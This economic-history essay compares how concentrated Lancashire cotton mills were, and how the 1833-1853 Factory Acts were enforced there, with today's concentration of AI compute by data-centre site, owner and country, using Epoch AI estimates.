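Lancashire covers about 1.3 per cent of the United Kingdom's land but had 62 per cent of the cotton mills in 1838, according to Crafts and Wolf in *Competing successfully in a globalising world*. Its share of the spindles rose from 66 per cent in 1850 to 79 per cent in 1903. Of the 148 areas that Crafts and Wolf compared for 1838, 92 had no cotton industry.

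They also calculated a Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, by squaring each county's share of the mills and adding up the squares. The index is 1 if a single county has every mill, and 1/n if n counties have equal shares. For the mills of the United Kingdom it was 0.404, about what two and a half equal counties would give. Within Lancashire, the same calculation for the 31 areas gives 0.106, equivalent to between nine and ten equal areas. The industry had therefore gathered in one part of the country, though not in a single town.

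The advertisements that Maw and colleagues studied are consistent with this. After 1810, a smaller share of the machinery for sale was in the main centres of Manchester, Stockport, Glasgow and Belfast. The share in the smaller towns within about 15 miles of them rose from 17 to 27 per cent, and the share from everywhere else fell. Most of the advertisements were for used machines, often after a bankruptcy, so they are only an indirect guide to where firms were spinning. But they suggest that much of the industry's concentration took place in towns such as Bolton, Oldham and Ashton.

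### Why crowded districts lasted

Warehouses, not mills, were the most valuable business property in Manchester. Lloyd-Jones found that warehouses made up 48 per cent of its assessed value in 1815, while cotton factories made up 6 per cent. The assessments left out machinery and power, but including them would have had to raise the factories' value eightfold to match the warehouses. By 1825 the factories' share had risen to 12.5 per cent.

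About two-thirds of the warehouses whose business Lloyd-Jones could identify were in the cotton trade. They stored and sold goods, and master weavers also used them to organise production, handing out factory-spun yarn to handloom weavers and checking and paying for the finished cloth. Clerks, packers, paper makers and packing-case makers worked around these warehouses. A writer quoted on The Victorian Web lists them among the trades that depended on cotton.

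Machine makers gathered in the same district. By the 1820s, sellers of used machines were naming makers such as Isaac Dobson of Bolton and Sharp, Roberts & Co. of Manchester in their advertisements, because buyers had come to associate those names with quality. Credit was also easier to find there. Manchester was the main source of merchant capital for Lancashire firms, and Preston's mill building surged in the 1840s, when lenders in the north of England had plenty of money to lend.

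The economist Alfred Marshall, writing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, explained why such places, which he called industrial districts, last. Skilled workers move to a district with many employers because they can find another job there if one firm closes. Employers then move there to hire them. A hundred mills could keep a specialised machine maker in business where a single mill could not, and all of them benefit from having the maker nearby. New methods also spread quickly among people who live and work close together.

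Crafts and Wolf found strong effects of this general kind. Their model predicts about 30,600 cotton workers in Manchester in 1838; the actual number was 39,363. The prediction falls to about 4,100 if Manchester is given only average access to population, and to about 10,800 if it is given average coal prices. These estimates rest on a single year, but mill owners were clearly willing to pay more for the district's advantages. Around 1830 even farm labourers near Manchester earned about 25 pence a day, against an average of 18 pence across all the areas in the study.

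Marshall's account also helps explain why the firms could stay small. A spinner who could hire trained workers, buy machines and sell yarn within a few miles had less need to do everything under one roof. Crafts and Wolf describe the Lancashire industry as a network of many small, specialised firms that depended on one another. The advantages that drew mills together therefore also helped keep them numerous.

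### Fewer workplaces than what?

The number of cotton mills to oversee grew as the industry moved to steam. If the four inspectors of 1833 had divided the cotton mills of 1838 equally, each would have had about 456, plus any woollen, flax and silk mills. The same division of the 143 cotton mills of 1787 would have given each about 36. A water-powered industry of the same size might have needed even more mills, because mills tended to be larger where coal was cheap, but the returns aren't enough to tell.

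The number of workplaces fell much more when spinning moved out of people's homes. In 1784 Arkwright estimated that England had about 283,000 spindles on spinning jennies, the hand-powered machines that preceded the mule. He thought two-thirds of the jennies were in workers' homes. If those had 16 spindles each, as Maw and colleagues assume, there were about 5,300 of them, nearly three times the number of cotton mills in 1838. Arkwright was guessing about machines that were not his own, but four men could not have regularly visited even half that number.

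Water mills had begun to replace home spinning before any cotton mill had a rotative steam engine, so steam was only partly responsible for the move out of homes. Weaving moved into factories later. In 1834 a witness told Parliament that Preston still had about 3,000 handloom weavers, with another 10,000 in the surrounding district. Each new weaving factory gave inspectors one more building to visit, but it replaced many homes they had never inspected.

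## Were town mills easier to inspect than river mills?

An inspector spent less time travelling between the town mills of Lancashire than he would have between the scattered river mills of Derbyshire or Scotland. But it was not always easier in town mills to see what an owner wanted to hide, or to win the case in court.

### Visitors from the neighbourhood

The Factory Act of 1802 left inspection to people who lived nearby. It dealt mainly with apprentices, many of them pauper children whom parishes had sent to remote water mills. According to the text in Education UK's *Factory Act 1802*, it covered any mill with at least three apprentices or 20 other workers, limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day and phased out their night work by 1804.

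Every year the owner had to register the mill with the county's clerk of the peace. The justices of the peace, unpaid local magistrates, had to appoint two visitors with no interest in any mill, normally a justice and a clergyman. A county with six or more mills could have several pairs, one for each district. The visitors could enter a mill whenever it was working, and they reported to the justices in writing. Owners who broke the rules faced fines of £2 to £5, half of which went to the informer.

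This system of inspection hardly operated, although few could have involved shorter journeys. *Factory Act Legislation*, a prize essay, blames this on the justices, who neglected to appoint visitors. The Act also made no one responsible for finding mills missing from the book.

Later Acts changed the rules more than the enforcement. In 1819 Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills, and in 1831 it limited everyone under 18 to 12 hours a day. But the 1831 law still had no enforcement procedure, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. In the 1833 Act, Parliament attributed these failures partly to a lack of officers "whose special Duty it was" to enforce the law. The visitors of 1802 would have lived closer to the mills than any government inspector, but inspecting mills was not their main job.

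### Four inspectors and their superintendents

Education UK's *Factories Act 1833* gives the new rules in full. In most textile mills, nobody under 18 could work at night, or for more than 12 hours a day or 69 hours a week. Children under nine could not work at all, except in silk mills. Parliament also phased in a limit of nine hours a day and 48 hours a week for children under 13.

The four inspectors could enter any mill while it was working, day or night, and question anyone there under oath. They could make binding rules and order owners to keep registers of children's hours and send in information. Like magistrates, they could also convict owners.

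An inspector could ask the Home Secretary to appoint superintendents to help him. Martin counts eight at the start. They had the right to enter a mill's schoolroom and its counting-house, where the clerks kept the books, but not the rooms where manufacturing took place. A superintendent could therefore read in the register that a boy of 12 had gone home at three o'clock, but had no right to check whether the boy was still at his machine.

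According to Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, the next major Act, in 1844, was drafted by Leonard Horner, who had moved from the Scottish district to Lancashire in 1836. The Act turned many of the inspectors' own regulations into law and took away their power to convict, so they had to bring every case before magistrates. It also cut children's hours to six and a half a day and gave women the same protection as workers aged 13 to 18. The superintendents became sub-inspectors, and by 1845 there were 15 of them.

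### How often could an inspector call?

The Act of 1833 covered wool, flax and silk mills as well as cotton mills. UK Parliament puts the total at 4,000 mills, or 1,000 for each inspector. Suppose an inspector visited mills on 200 days a year, worked ten hours a day and needed two hours in each mill. If travelling to each mill took t hours, he could visit 10 ÷ (2 + t) mills a day.

| | Visits a day | Visits a year | Time between visits to the same mill |
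|---|---|---|---|
| Mills two hours apart | 2.5 | 500 | 2 years |
| Mills half an hour apart | 4 | 800 | 15 months |
| No travel at all | 5 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| Mills two hours apart, with eight extra staff | 2.5 each | 500 each | 8 months |

With 3,000 mills instead of 4,000, each of these intervals would be a quarter shorter. An inspector could make 60 per cent more visits if the mills were half an hour apart instead of two hours. But even if all 1,000 mills had been on a single street, the inspector would have reached each one only once a year. Eight extra staff would have made more difference than eliminating travel time, though until 1844 the superintendents had no right to see the machines.

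The assumed rates are close to the rate in Horner's district. Cawood reports that Horner inspected 596 mills and began prosecutions against 114 owners in the five weeks after he took over Lancashire. That is about 20 mills every working day, so his superintendents almost certainly made many of the visits. He had five superintendents by the end of the year, and if all of them took part, the six men averaged just over three mills a day each.

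In a report to the Home Secretary in *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner described a more ordinary quarter, the last of 1838. He listed visits to Manchester and 17 other places, including Oldham, Rochdale, Bury, Burnley and Colne, all within about 30 miles of Manchester. But he and his four superintendents had also spent much of their time compiling a return for the House of Commons, probably the Factory Return of 1838, on the workers and motive power in every factory. Shorter journeys did not reduce this work. One superintendent had done nothing else for more than a month and needed nearly as long again to finish.

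Travel took up part of the day even in Lancashire. In September 1843 Horner told his wife that he had read the first two books of *Paradise Lost*, more than 1,800 lines, in a hired carriage on one of his tours. At first the inspectors also had to pay for travel and lodging out of their £1,000 salaries. They often dined or stayed with mill owners, and sometimes borrowed the owners' carriages. An inspector in a remote valley probably had fewer alternatives to the owner's hospitality than one in Manchester.

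### "Detached and out-lying mills"

Malm reports that when a parliamentary committee asked Horner in 1840 where he found the most violations of the Act, he answered "in the detached and out-lying mills" on streams. Most of Lancashire's cotton industry already ran on steam, so if the minority of mills on streams produced most of the offences, their owners must have broken the law much more often than other mill owners. Horner could speak only of the offences he and his staff had found, but he knew both kinds of mill well.

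Court records support his view. Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) compared how inspectors enforced the Act against different kinds of mill, and found a close correlation between reliance on water power and court action in Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire between 1834 and 1836. According to Malm's summary, owners of water mills committed more offences, were more likely to be prosecuted and received stiffer penalties than owners of steam mills, and this pattern lasted another two decades.

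There was little real enforcement in the first part of that period. Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) dates its start to after the factory census of 1835. The early figures therefore cover a short time, when inspectors were still working out their methods and owners were still learning the rules. The later pattern and Horner's answer, given after four years in Lancashire, are more persuasive.

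Neither source shows that town mills were easier to inspect, however. The number of prosecutions per mill depends on three things:

prosecutions = offences × share that inspectors discover × share that they take to court

Marvel found more prosecutions at the remote river mills than at town mills. If remote mills were harder to inspect, inspectors would have discovered a smaller share of the offences there, which would have reduced the number of prosecutions. Either remoteness hid very few offences, or river mill owners broke the law so often that inspectors caught many of them anyway.

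Remoteness could also have encouraged offences, because an owner who expected no visitors had less fear of being caught. But the owners of water mills had other reasons to break the law, which would have applied even if an inspector had lived nearby.

### Making up for dry weeks

Workers at water mills had to make up time lost to droughts and floods. The royal commission of 1833 found that they commonly worked an extra half-hour or hour a day to do so, and occasionally two hours.

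Parliament allowed for this in the Act. If a mill lost time through too little or too much water, its owner could add three hours a week to the legal limits until the workers had made up the loss, but no later than six months after it occurred. This was much less than some owners needed. The Gregs' mill at Quarry Bank lost a quarter of its work in dry weeks, or about 17 of 69 hours, and each such week would take nearly six weeks to recover at the legal rate. In six months the mill could legally add 78 hours, enough to make up only four or five dry weeks.

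These limits applied only to workers under 18, but adults often could not work without their help. Spinners, for example, needed young assistants, called piecers, to join broken threads. Nardinelli infers from 1835 figures for particular districts and factories that the proportion of children in the workforce was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills than in steam mills. At the lower end of that range, he estimates, children made up 21 per cent of workers in water mills and 14 per cent in steam mills. In Manchester the figure was 11 per cent. With more children in a water mill, an inspector had more chances to find one working illegally.

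Mill size also complicates the comparison. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), Jane Takes On History's summary of Marvel's argument, says the heavily penalised mills were the smaller ones, which mostly ran on water. *The Industrial Revolution* likewise groups small mills and water mills together as the worst in every respect at the time of the 1833 commission. Some of the offences may therefore have had more to do with firms being small and struggling than with being on a river.

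Comparing isolated steam mills with water mills in towns would help to separate the effect of lost time from that of distance. The dates of the offences would also help, because if owners broke the law to recover lost time, violations should have increased after droughts and floods. Marvel's results, as Malm reports them, concern the source of power, not the distance from a town. Given the arithmetic of the overtime allowance, lost time was a sufficient motive for many of the offences, and distance may have added to them.

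Water mills were harder to inspect than steam mills in one way, wherever they stood. Suppose an inspector found a boy of 15 still at his machine after 12 hours' work. In a steam mill this was an offence, unless a serious breakdown had recently stopped work. In a water mill it might be legal, because workers could make up time lost to problems with the river in the previous six months. The inspector then had to find out how much time the mill had lost and how much of it the workers had already made up.

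### Cases that reached the courts

Inspectors did not prosecute every offence they found. According to Martin, they preferred persuasion, and Horner often settled matters such as faulty age certificates by getting a promise from the owner. He was more willing to go to court over excessive hours. This probably increased the share of water mills in the court records, because low water tempted their owners to work excessive hours. A town mill that employed under-age children with false papers was less likely to appear in those records.

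Magistrates could also defeat a good case, and in the cotton districts many of them owned mills. In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworth brothers at Bolton for many breaches, including employing children without a surgeon's certificate. The mill owners sat in court beside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds. For three others, the magistrates imposed the minimum penalty of 60 shillings, plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood comments that paying such fines was cheaper than ceasing to employ the children.

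Horner tried again in 1840, using a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted employing a child under 13 illegally. The magistrates agreed that the offence had occurred but acquitted the firm because it had not been "wilfully or grossly negligent". They fined the child's father 20 shillings instead. The Ashworths' large firm ran water mills, so its acquittal does not fit the general pattern of stiffer penalties for such mills.

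Mill owners had strong local influence in the towns as well. Horner accused the magistrates of Bury, Rochdale and Huddersfield of abusing the Act, and in 1849 he complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. The 1840 committee wanted to bar mill owners from hearing factory cases. Mills close together were quicker to reach, but their owners also had more influence over the local courts.

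Historians have argued over how well the prosecutions worked. A. E. Peacock called them successful in the title of a 1984 article. Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985), and Nardinelli suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). Peacock then asked whether there was "a hidden consensus" in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985). The practices Martin describes limit what either side could prove from convictions. Inspectors who took only their strongest cases to court could win most of them while many owners went on breaking the law. A low conviction rate could also reflect hostile magistrates.

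### What a town mill could hide

On 23 November 1838 Horner noticed a girl in a mill near Bury who looked too young to be working 12 hours a day. A certificate more than two years old gave her age as 13. Her father, who employed her as his piecer, admitted that she was between 11 and 12, so she had been working those hours since she was little more than nine. Horner believed that the owner had not known and that someone must have obtained the certificate from the surgeon by fraud.

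The mill stood in the middle of the cotton district, and Horner's staff had presumably visited it before. Horner supposed that the girl had been absent or hidden then, because news of an inspector's arrival spread quickly and offenders took "all means to escape detection". Warnings may well have travelled faster in a town. A visit to one mill could alert all the others in the street, whereas an isolated mill might have no warning until the inspector's carriage came up the valley.

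False proof of age worked equally well in town and river mills. England had no general registration of births until 1837, so under the 1833 Act a surgeon only had to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of the required age. Parents lied about their children's ages so that the children could earn a full day's wages, and Horner reported more forged and altered baptism certificates in late 1838 than in any earlier period. He tried using height and teeth to check children's ages. By 1840 the inspectors had also taken control of appointing the surgeons.

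Shift work was even harder to detect. Parliament had expected owners to employ two sets of children, each for half of the day, in a system called a relay. Some owners used "false relays", in which children worked several short periods spread across the day. An inspector who found a child at work in the morning and again in the evening could not tell how long the child had rested in between. You On AI Encyclopedia quotes one inspector as saying of a mill's hours and a person's that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other".

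Town mills were easier to watch because people in the surrounding streets, including rival owners, could see from the lit windows when a mill was running late. At an isolated mill, the witnesses were mostly its own workers and their families. But as long as the law limited each child's hours and not the mill's, a mill could run late legally, so lit windows were weak evidence of an offence.

Children in towns also had a choice of employers. Under the 1833 Act, a child who had worked less than nine hours in one mill could work the remainder in another on the same day. To check the child's total hours, an inspector had to compare the registers of both firms, which was unnecessary at a mill with no others nearby.

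Parliament solved much of the relay problem by changing the law. In 1847 it limited women and young people to ten hours a day, but relays still made the limit hard to enforce. In 1849 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, thought it inadvisable to prosecute owners for using them. Horner objected that relays defeated the main purpose of the law, and Grey replied that he did not intend to interfere with the inspectors' discretion. An Act of 1853 then required every protected worker in a mill to work within the same 12 hours, either from six to six or from seven to seven. An inspector who found a child working at a machine at eight in the evening now had evidence of an offence without having to reconstruct the child's whole day.

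### Workers who talked

Horner relied on workers to tell him some of what he could not see himself. He met members of the Short-Time Committees, the workers' groups that campaigned for shorter hours, and encouraged his sub-inspectors to listen to them, although an earlier Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, had warned the inspectors in 1844 that contact with the committees would harm the public service.

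In 1849 a sub-inspector named Jones visited the Bracewell brothers' mill at Earby and found nothing wrong. That night a worker sent an anonymous tip, and Jones then discovered that the mill had been hiding under-age children in the latrines. Cawood attributes many of Horner's most spectacular prosecutions to such tips.

Villages such as Earby had informants too, but a town worker could more easily meet an inspector without the employer knowing, and could look for another job if the employer found out. An informant in a factory colony might lose a house as well as a job. Town workers were also afraid. Martin describes "blatant intimidation" of witnesses who depended on the accused owner for their living, which helps to explain why an anonymous tip was safer than giving evidence in court.

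Not all workers wanted the law enforced, either. The girl near Bury was working illegally for her own father, and Horner blamed parents and spinners as much as owners for children working excessive hours. In 1836 a crowd mobbed one of his superintendents, Charles Trimmer, near Oldham. The campaign for shorter hours had strong support among workers, but even families that supported it could need a child's wages.

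### Inspectors who could be bought

Trimmer also appeared to be keeping fines from a case in Macclesfield. John Heathcote, another of Horner's superintendents, failed to account promptly for fines he had collected from Rylands' mills. Daniel Webster, who worked under a different inspector, was notorious for favouritism, and the Home Secretary transferred him twice before he came to Horner's district in 1839. He lasted less than a year there before Horner found that he had taken money from mill owners. His replacement, William Miles, did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed.

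Horner tried to prevent such behaviour in August 1837 by instructing superintendents in writing never to accept any part of a fine and to make it known that they had no personal interest in prosecutions. He also sought proper expenses for them, and in 1844 the government agreed to pay for their travel at fixed mileage rates, plus 12 shillings for a night away from home.

The four inspectors differed as much as their assistants. James Stuart, who was responsible for Scotland until 1849, preferred informal warnings to prosecution, asked Home Secretaries to reduce penalties and publicly defended the use of relays. Martin calls him lax and possibly corrupt. A low number of prosecutions in Scotland would therefore be poor evidence that its mills obeyed the law. Concentration made these differences more important, because whoever held the Lancashire post was responsible for most of the cotton industry.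 Horner's diligence affected far more mills there than it would have in Scotland, but Stuart's leniency would also have affected far more mills if he had held that post.

In March 1855 Lancashire's mill owners formed an association, with Henry Ashworth as president, and denounced the way Horner conducted prosecutions. In November, as the National Association of Factory Occupiers, they petitioned Grey to remove him. Grey refused, though he had reprimanded Horner for provoking the owners and told him to moderate his reports.

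### A law that favoured steam

Shorter hours hurt mill owners who relied on rivers more than those who relied on coal. When Parliament was considering a ten-hour day in 1833, the owner of a water mill at Burley, in Yorkshire, warned that it would destroy many rural water mills and "drive the trade into large populous towns". He pointed out that a steam engine could start at any moment, while a water mill often had to stop. Edward Birkett, the book-keeper from the mill near Bingley, said he knew of three mills that their owners would have to abandon.

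Both men had an interest in exaggerating, but later events support part of their argument. An owner could respond to a shorter day by running the machines faster. To make as much in ten hours as in 12, the machines had to run 20 per cent faster, or the workers had to waste less time. In 1848 Horner asked people in Lancashire about the ten-hour limit, and a mill manager told him that the weavers were producing just as much cloth as before because "the engine has been speeded". An owner with a water wheel could not count on doing this, since a river's power could vary even within a day.

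According to Malm, owners of water mills therefore led the opposition to factory laws from the early 1830s to the early 1850s. The Ashworths and the Gregs headed the employers' associations, lobbied officials and negotiated with Parliament. The Gregs also owned steam mills, so their interests did not lie only in water power.

Marvel went further and proposed that large manufacturers with steam mills had wanted the 1833 Act to raise their smaller competitors' costs. The large manufacturers employed fewer children and lost less time to the weather, so they could obey the law more cheaply. The heavier penalties for water mills fit this theory, but Jane Takes On History acknowledges that Marvel was not certain whether they resulted from the influence of large firms or simply from more offences.

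The evidence for such a motive is weaker than the evidence that the law favoured steam. Malm finds that steam-mill owners generally opposed the ten-hour day too, and Martin describes most textile employers in 1833 as hostile or ambivalent towards the Act. In 1836 manufacturers pressed the government for a bill to weaken the Act. The bill passed its second reading by only two votes, and the government then abandoned it. Parliament had also given water mills their overtime allowance, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had wanted to ruin them. Large firms became more favourable to regulation from the late 1840s, by which time they had adapted to it.

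Regulation may have hastened the move to steam, but it cannot have started it, because the move began more than forty years before the 1833 Act. Malm argues that the threat of a ten-hour limit was already discouraging investment in water power in the early 1830s, and that the 1847 Act made water power unviable for cotton mills. If he is right, the hours laws pushed production towards the towns as well as regulating it there. Some of the mills that Horner had found hardest to control would then have closed because they could not make money within the legal hours, whether or not an inspector reached them.

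## How concentrated is AI compute?

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and most of it is in the United States. Compute is much less concentrated by site. The largest data centre has roughly 4 per cent of the total, and the five largest have about 12 per cent between them.

The factory inspectors of the 1830s could order mill owners to send in figures. Epoch AI, whose database is the main public source on large AI data centres, has no such power, so it relies on satellite images, permits and whatever companies disclose.

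### Working out a site's size from its cooling fans

AI chips give off so much heat that most large data centres need cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, along with the number and size of their fans. It has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes. The next step is a short formula:

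IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A calculation based on the water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

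Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips are inside a data centre from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, and servers and networking multiply that by 1.74, as Epoch AI assumes for many systems, a building with 100 MW of IT power holds about 57,000 chips. If each chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as Google's TPUv7 is, the building has about 132,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

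Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. It compares several sources where it can. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, six sources gave a total power of between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI treated the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

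The number of sites also depends on Epoch AI's rule that buildings count as one site only if they are close together and share a hardware owner or operator. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centres near Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and counts them as separate sites. An inspector could visit all three on one trip, as Horner could visit several mills in Bury. Epoch AI also counts SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, although both are in Memphis.

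### What share do the largest sites hold?

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Some had no chips running yet. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 20 of the 96 sites in the database on 18 November were still under construction.

To calculate shares, we need a world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up deliveries from five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which came to about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates about 16 million H100e were running by then if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year. Starting from 16 million, that makes about 42 million by the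 end of 2026, or roughly 40 million in late November.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100e | IT power (MW) | Share of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 3.7% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 2.5% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 2.0% |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1.9% |
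| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1.9% |
| All five | | | 4,851,000 | 4,419 | 12% |

Epoch AI listed these users in June 2026, and they may have changed since. New Carlisle, in Indiana, draws more power than Abilene but has less compute, because its chips do fewer calculations per watt.

These shares are only as accurate as the estimate of the world total. If the total were 30 million, Colossus 2 would have 5 per cent and the top five 16 per cent. If it were 50 million, they would have 3 and 10 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that its whole database covered 46 per cent of the world's running AI compute on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

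Even so, AI compute is far more concentrated by site than cotton spinning was. In 1838, a mill with 1,126 workers, as many as Kennedy's whole firm once had in Manchester, would have employed about 0.4 per cent of the cotton workforce, and ninety-nine mills of average size about 5 per cent. But more than half of all AI compute is probably at sites that Epoch AI does not cover. Epoch AI expects to miss many data centres under 100 MW and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024.

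### Why 99 sites is not growth from 13

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. Coverage reached 26 per cent in March 2026 and 44 per cent, across 86 sites, in September. These figures measure how much of the world's AI compute the database covers, so the rise does not show that large sites tripled their share of the total.

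Much of the increase came from Epoch AI finding sites that already existed. It also began covering more countries, and it accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so the 99 sites are not simply the world's 99 largest. A fair test of whether compute is becoming more concentrated has to follow a fixed number of sites, such as the largest one or the largest five.

Counting unfinished buildings causes a similar problem. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 sites, in operation or under construction, had a combined 12 million H100e, or about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Those figures imply a world total of 44 million H100e in July, more than the estimate for November. The 12 million probably includes capacity that was still under construction.

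### Five owners

The largest cloud and computing companies are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems built since 2019, finds that the share belonging to governments and universities shrank as companies' share grew.

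One company can own a large share of AI compute but spread it across many sites. Google, for example, has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But it owns none of the five largest sites. Epoch AI's June 2026 list shows 13 Google data centres running, the largest of which, at Pryor in Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e. To see what Google's head office could report, an inspector would have to visit all 13, plus other sites that Epoch AI has not found or does not cover.

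Most cotton mills were in Lancashire, but a great many firms owned them. The factory inspector Leonard Horner could reach the mills relatively easily, while their owners found it hard to agree. AI compute has the opposite pattern, so a regulator could learn about most of the world's compute by getting complete records from five companies, wherever their chips were.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that provides it, and some jointly owned data centres as belonging to the technology company alone. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, for example, will belong partly to outside investors. The 71 per cent therefore reflects control of the chips, which may differ from legal or financial stakes in them.

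### Who uses the chips

Many of the best-known AI developers own very few chips. OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. It has also agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether or not they owned it. The last column compares its median estimates with the 16 million H100e then running.

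| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the total. If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e were running, and the share was 51 per cent. The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Google also rents chips to outside customers.

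The developers' share of training is harder to establish. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. If the other four did the same, the developers' research and development took up roughly 19 per cent of the world's running compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs. The final runs, which regulators worry about most, may therefore have needed only a small part of the world's compute, and a count of all AI chips is a poor guide to where those runs took place.

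OpenAI and Anthropic are probably increasing their share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with a combined 20 per cent and their share grew by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, because that pace would eventually require enormous growth in spending on chips.

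### The United States and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. These figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production, so they show where the chips ended up. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad.

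Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Estimates for individual Chinese sites are likely to be incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese AI supercomputers as a lower bound.

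China's known sites are small by American standards. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 5.5 per cent of Colossus 2's compute but nearly 14 per cent of its power, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts the compute figure at 7 per cent, which matches the 104,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Horinger to have by late December. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei was larger, with about 130,000 H100e in January, but that is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

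By the Herfindahl index, the cotton mills of 1838 were as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly across about two and a half counties. AI compute is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly across fewer than two countries, at most nine owners, and perhaps 200 sites. The site figure is the least certain because Epoch AI's list is incomplete. Still, most of the concentration that could help a regulator is in who owns the chips and which government has jurisdiction over them.

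### Is the largest site's share rising?

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre was Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with computing power equal to about 80,000 H100 chips (80,000 H100e). Colossus 1 overtook it the next month with 100,000 H100e. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI tested this rate by randomly varying each site's size and opening date, and most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

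The world total has grown at a similar pace, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The total was 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, so at that growth rate it was between 3 and 4 million when Colossus 1 took the lead.

| | Largest site | World compute running | Largest site's share | Top five's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
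| September 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 3–4 million | about 3% | no figure |
| December 2025 | 470,000 H100e | 16 million | 2.9% | 10% |
| March 2026 | 690,000 H100e | 20 million | 3.4% | 10% |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 40 million | 3.7% | 12% |

The largest site and the world total have therefore grown at roughly the same rate. The small rise since December 2025 is well within the margin of error, because Epoch AI expects even its estimates for record-holding sites to be off by more than a factor of 1.3 one time in five. An inspectorate that watched only the five largest sites would have covered about a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and would cover slightly more now.

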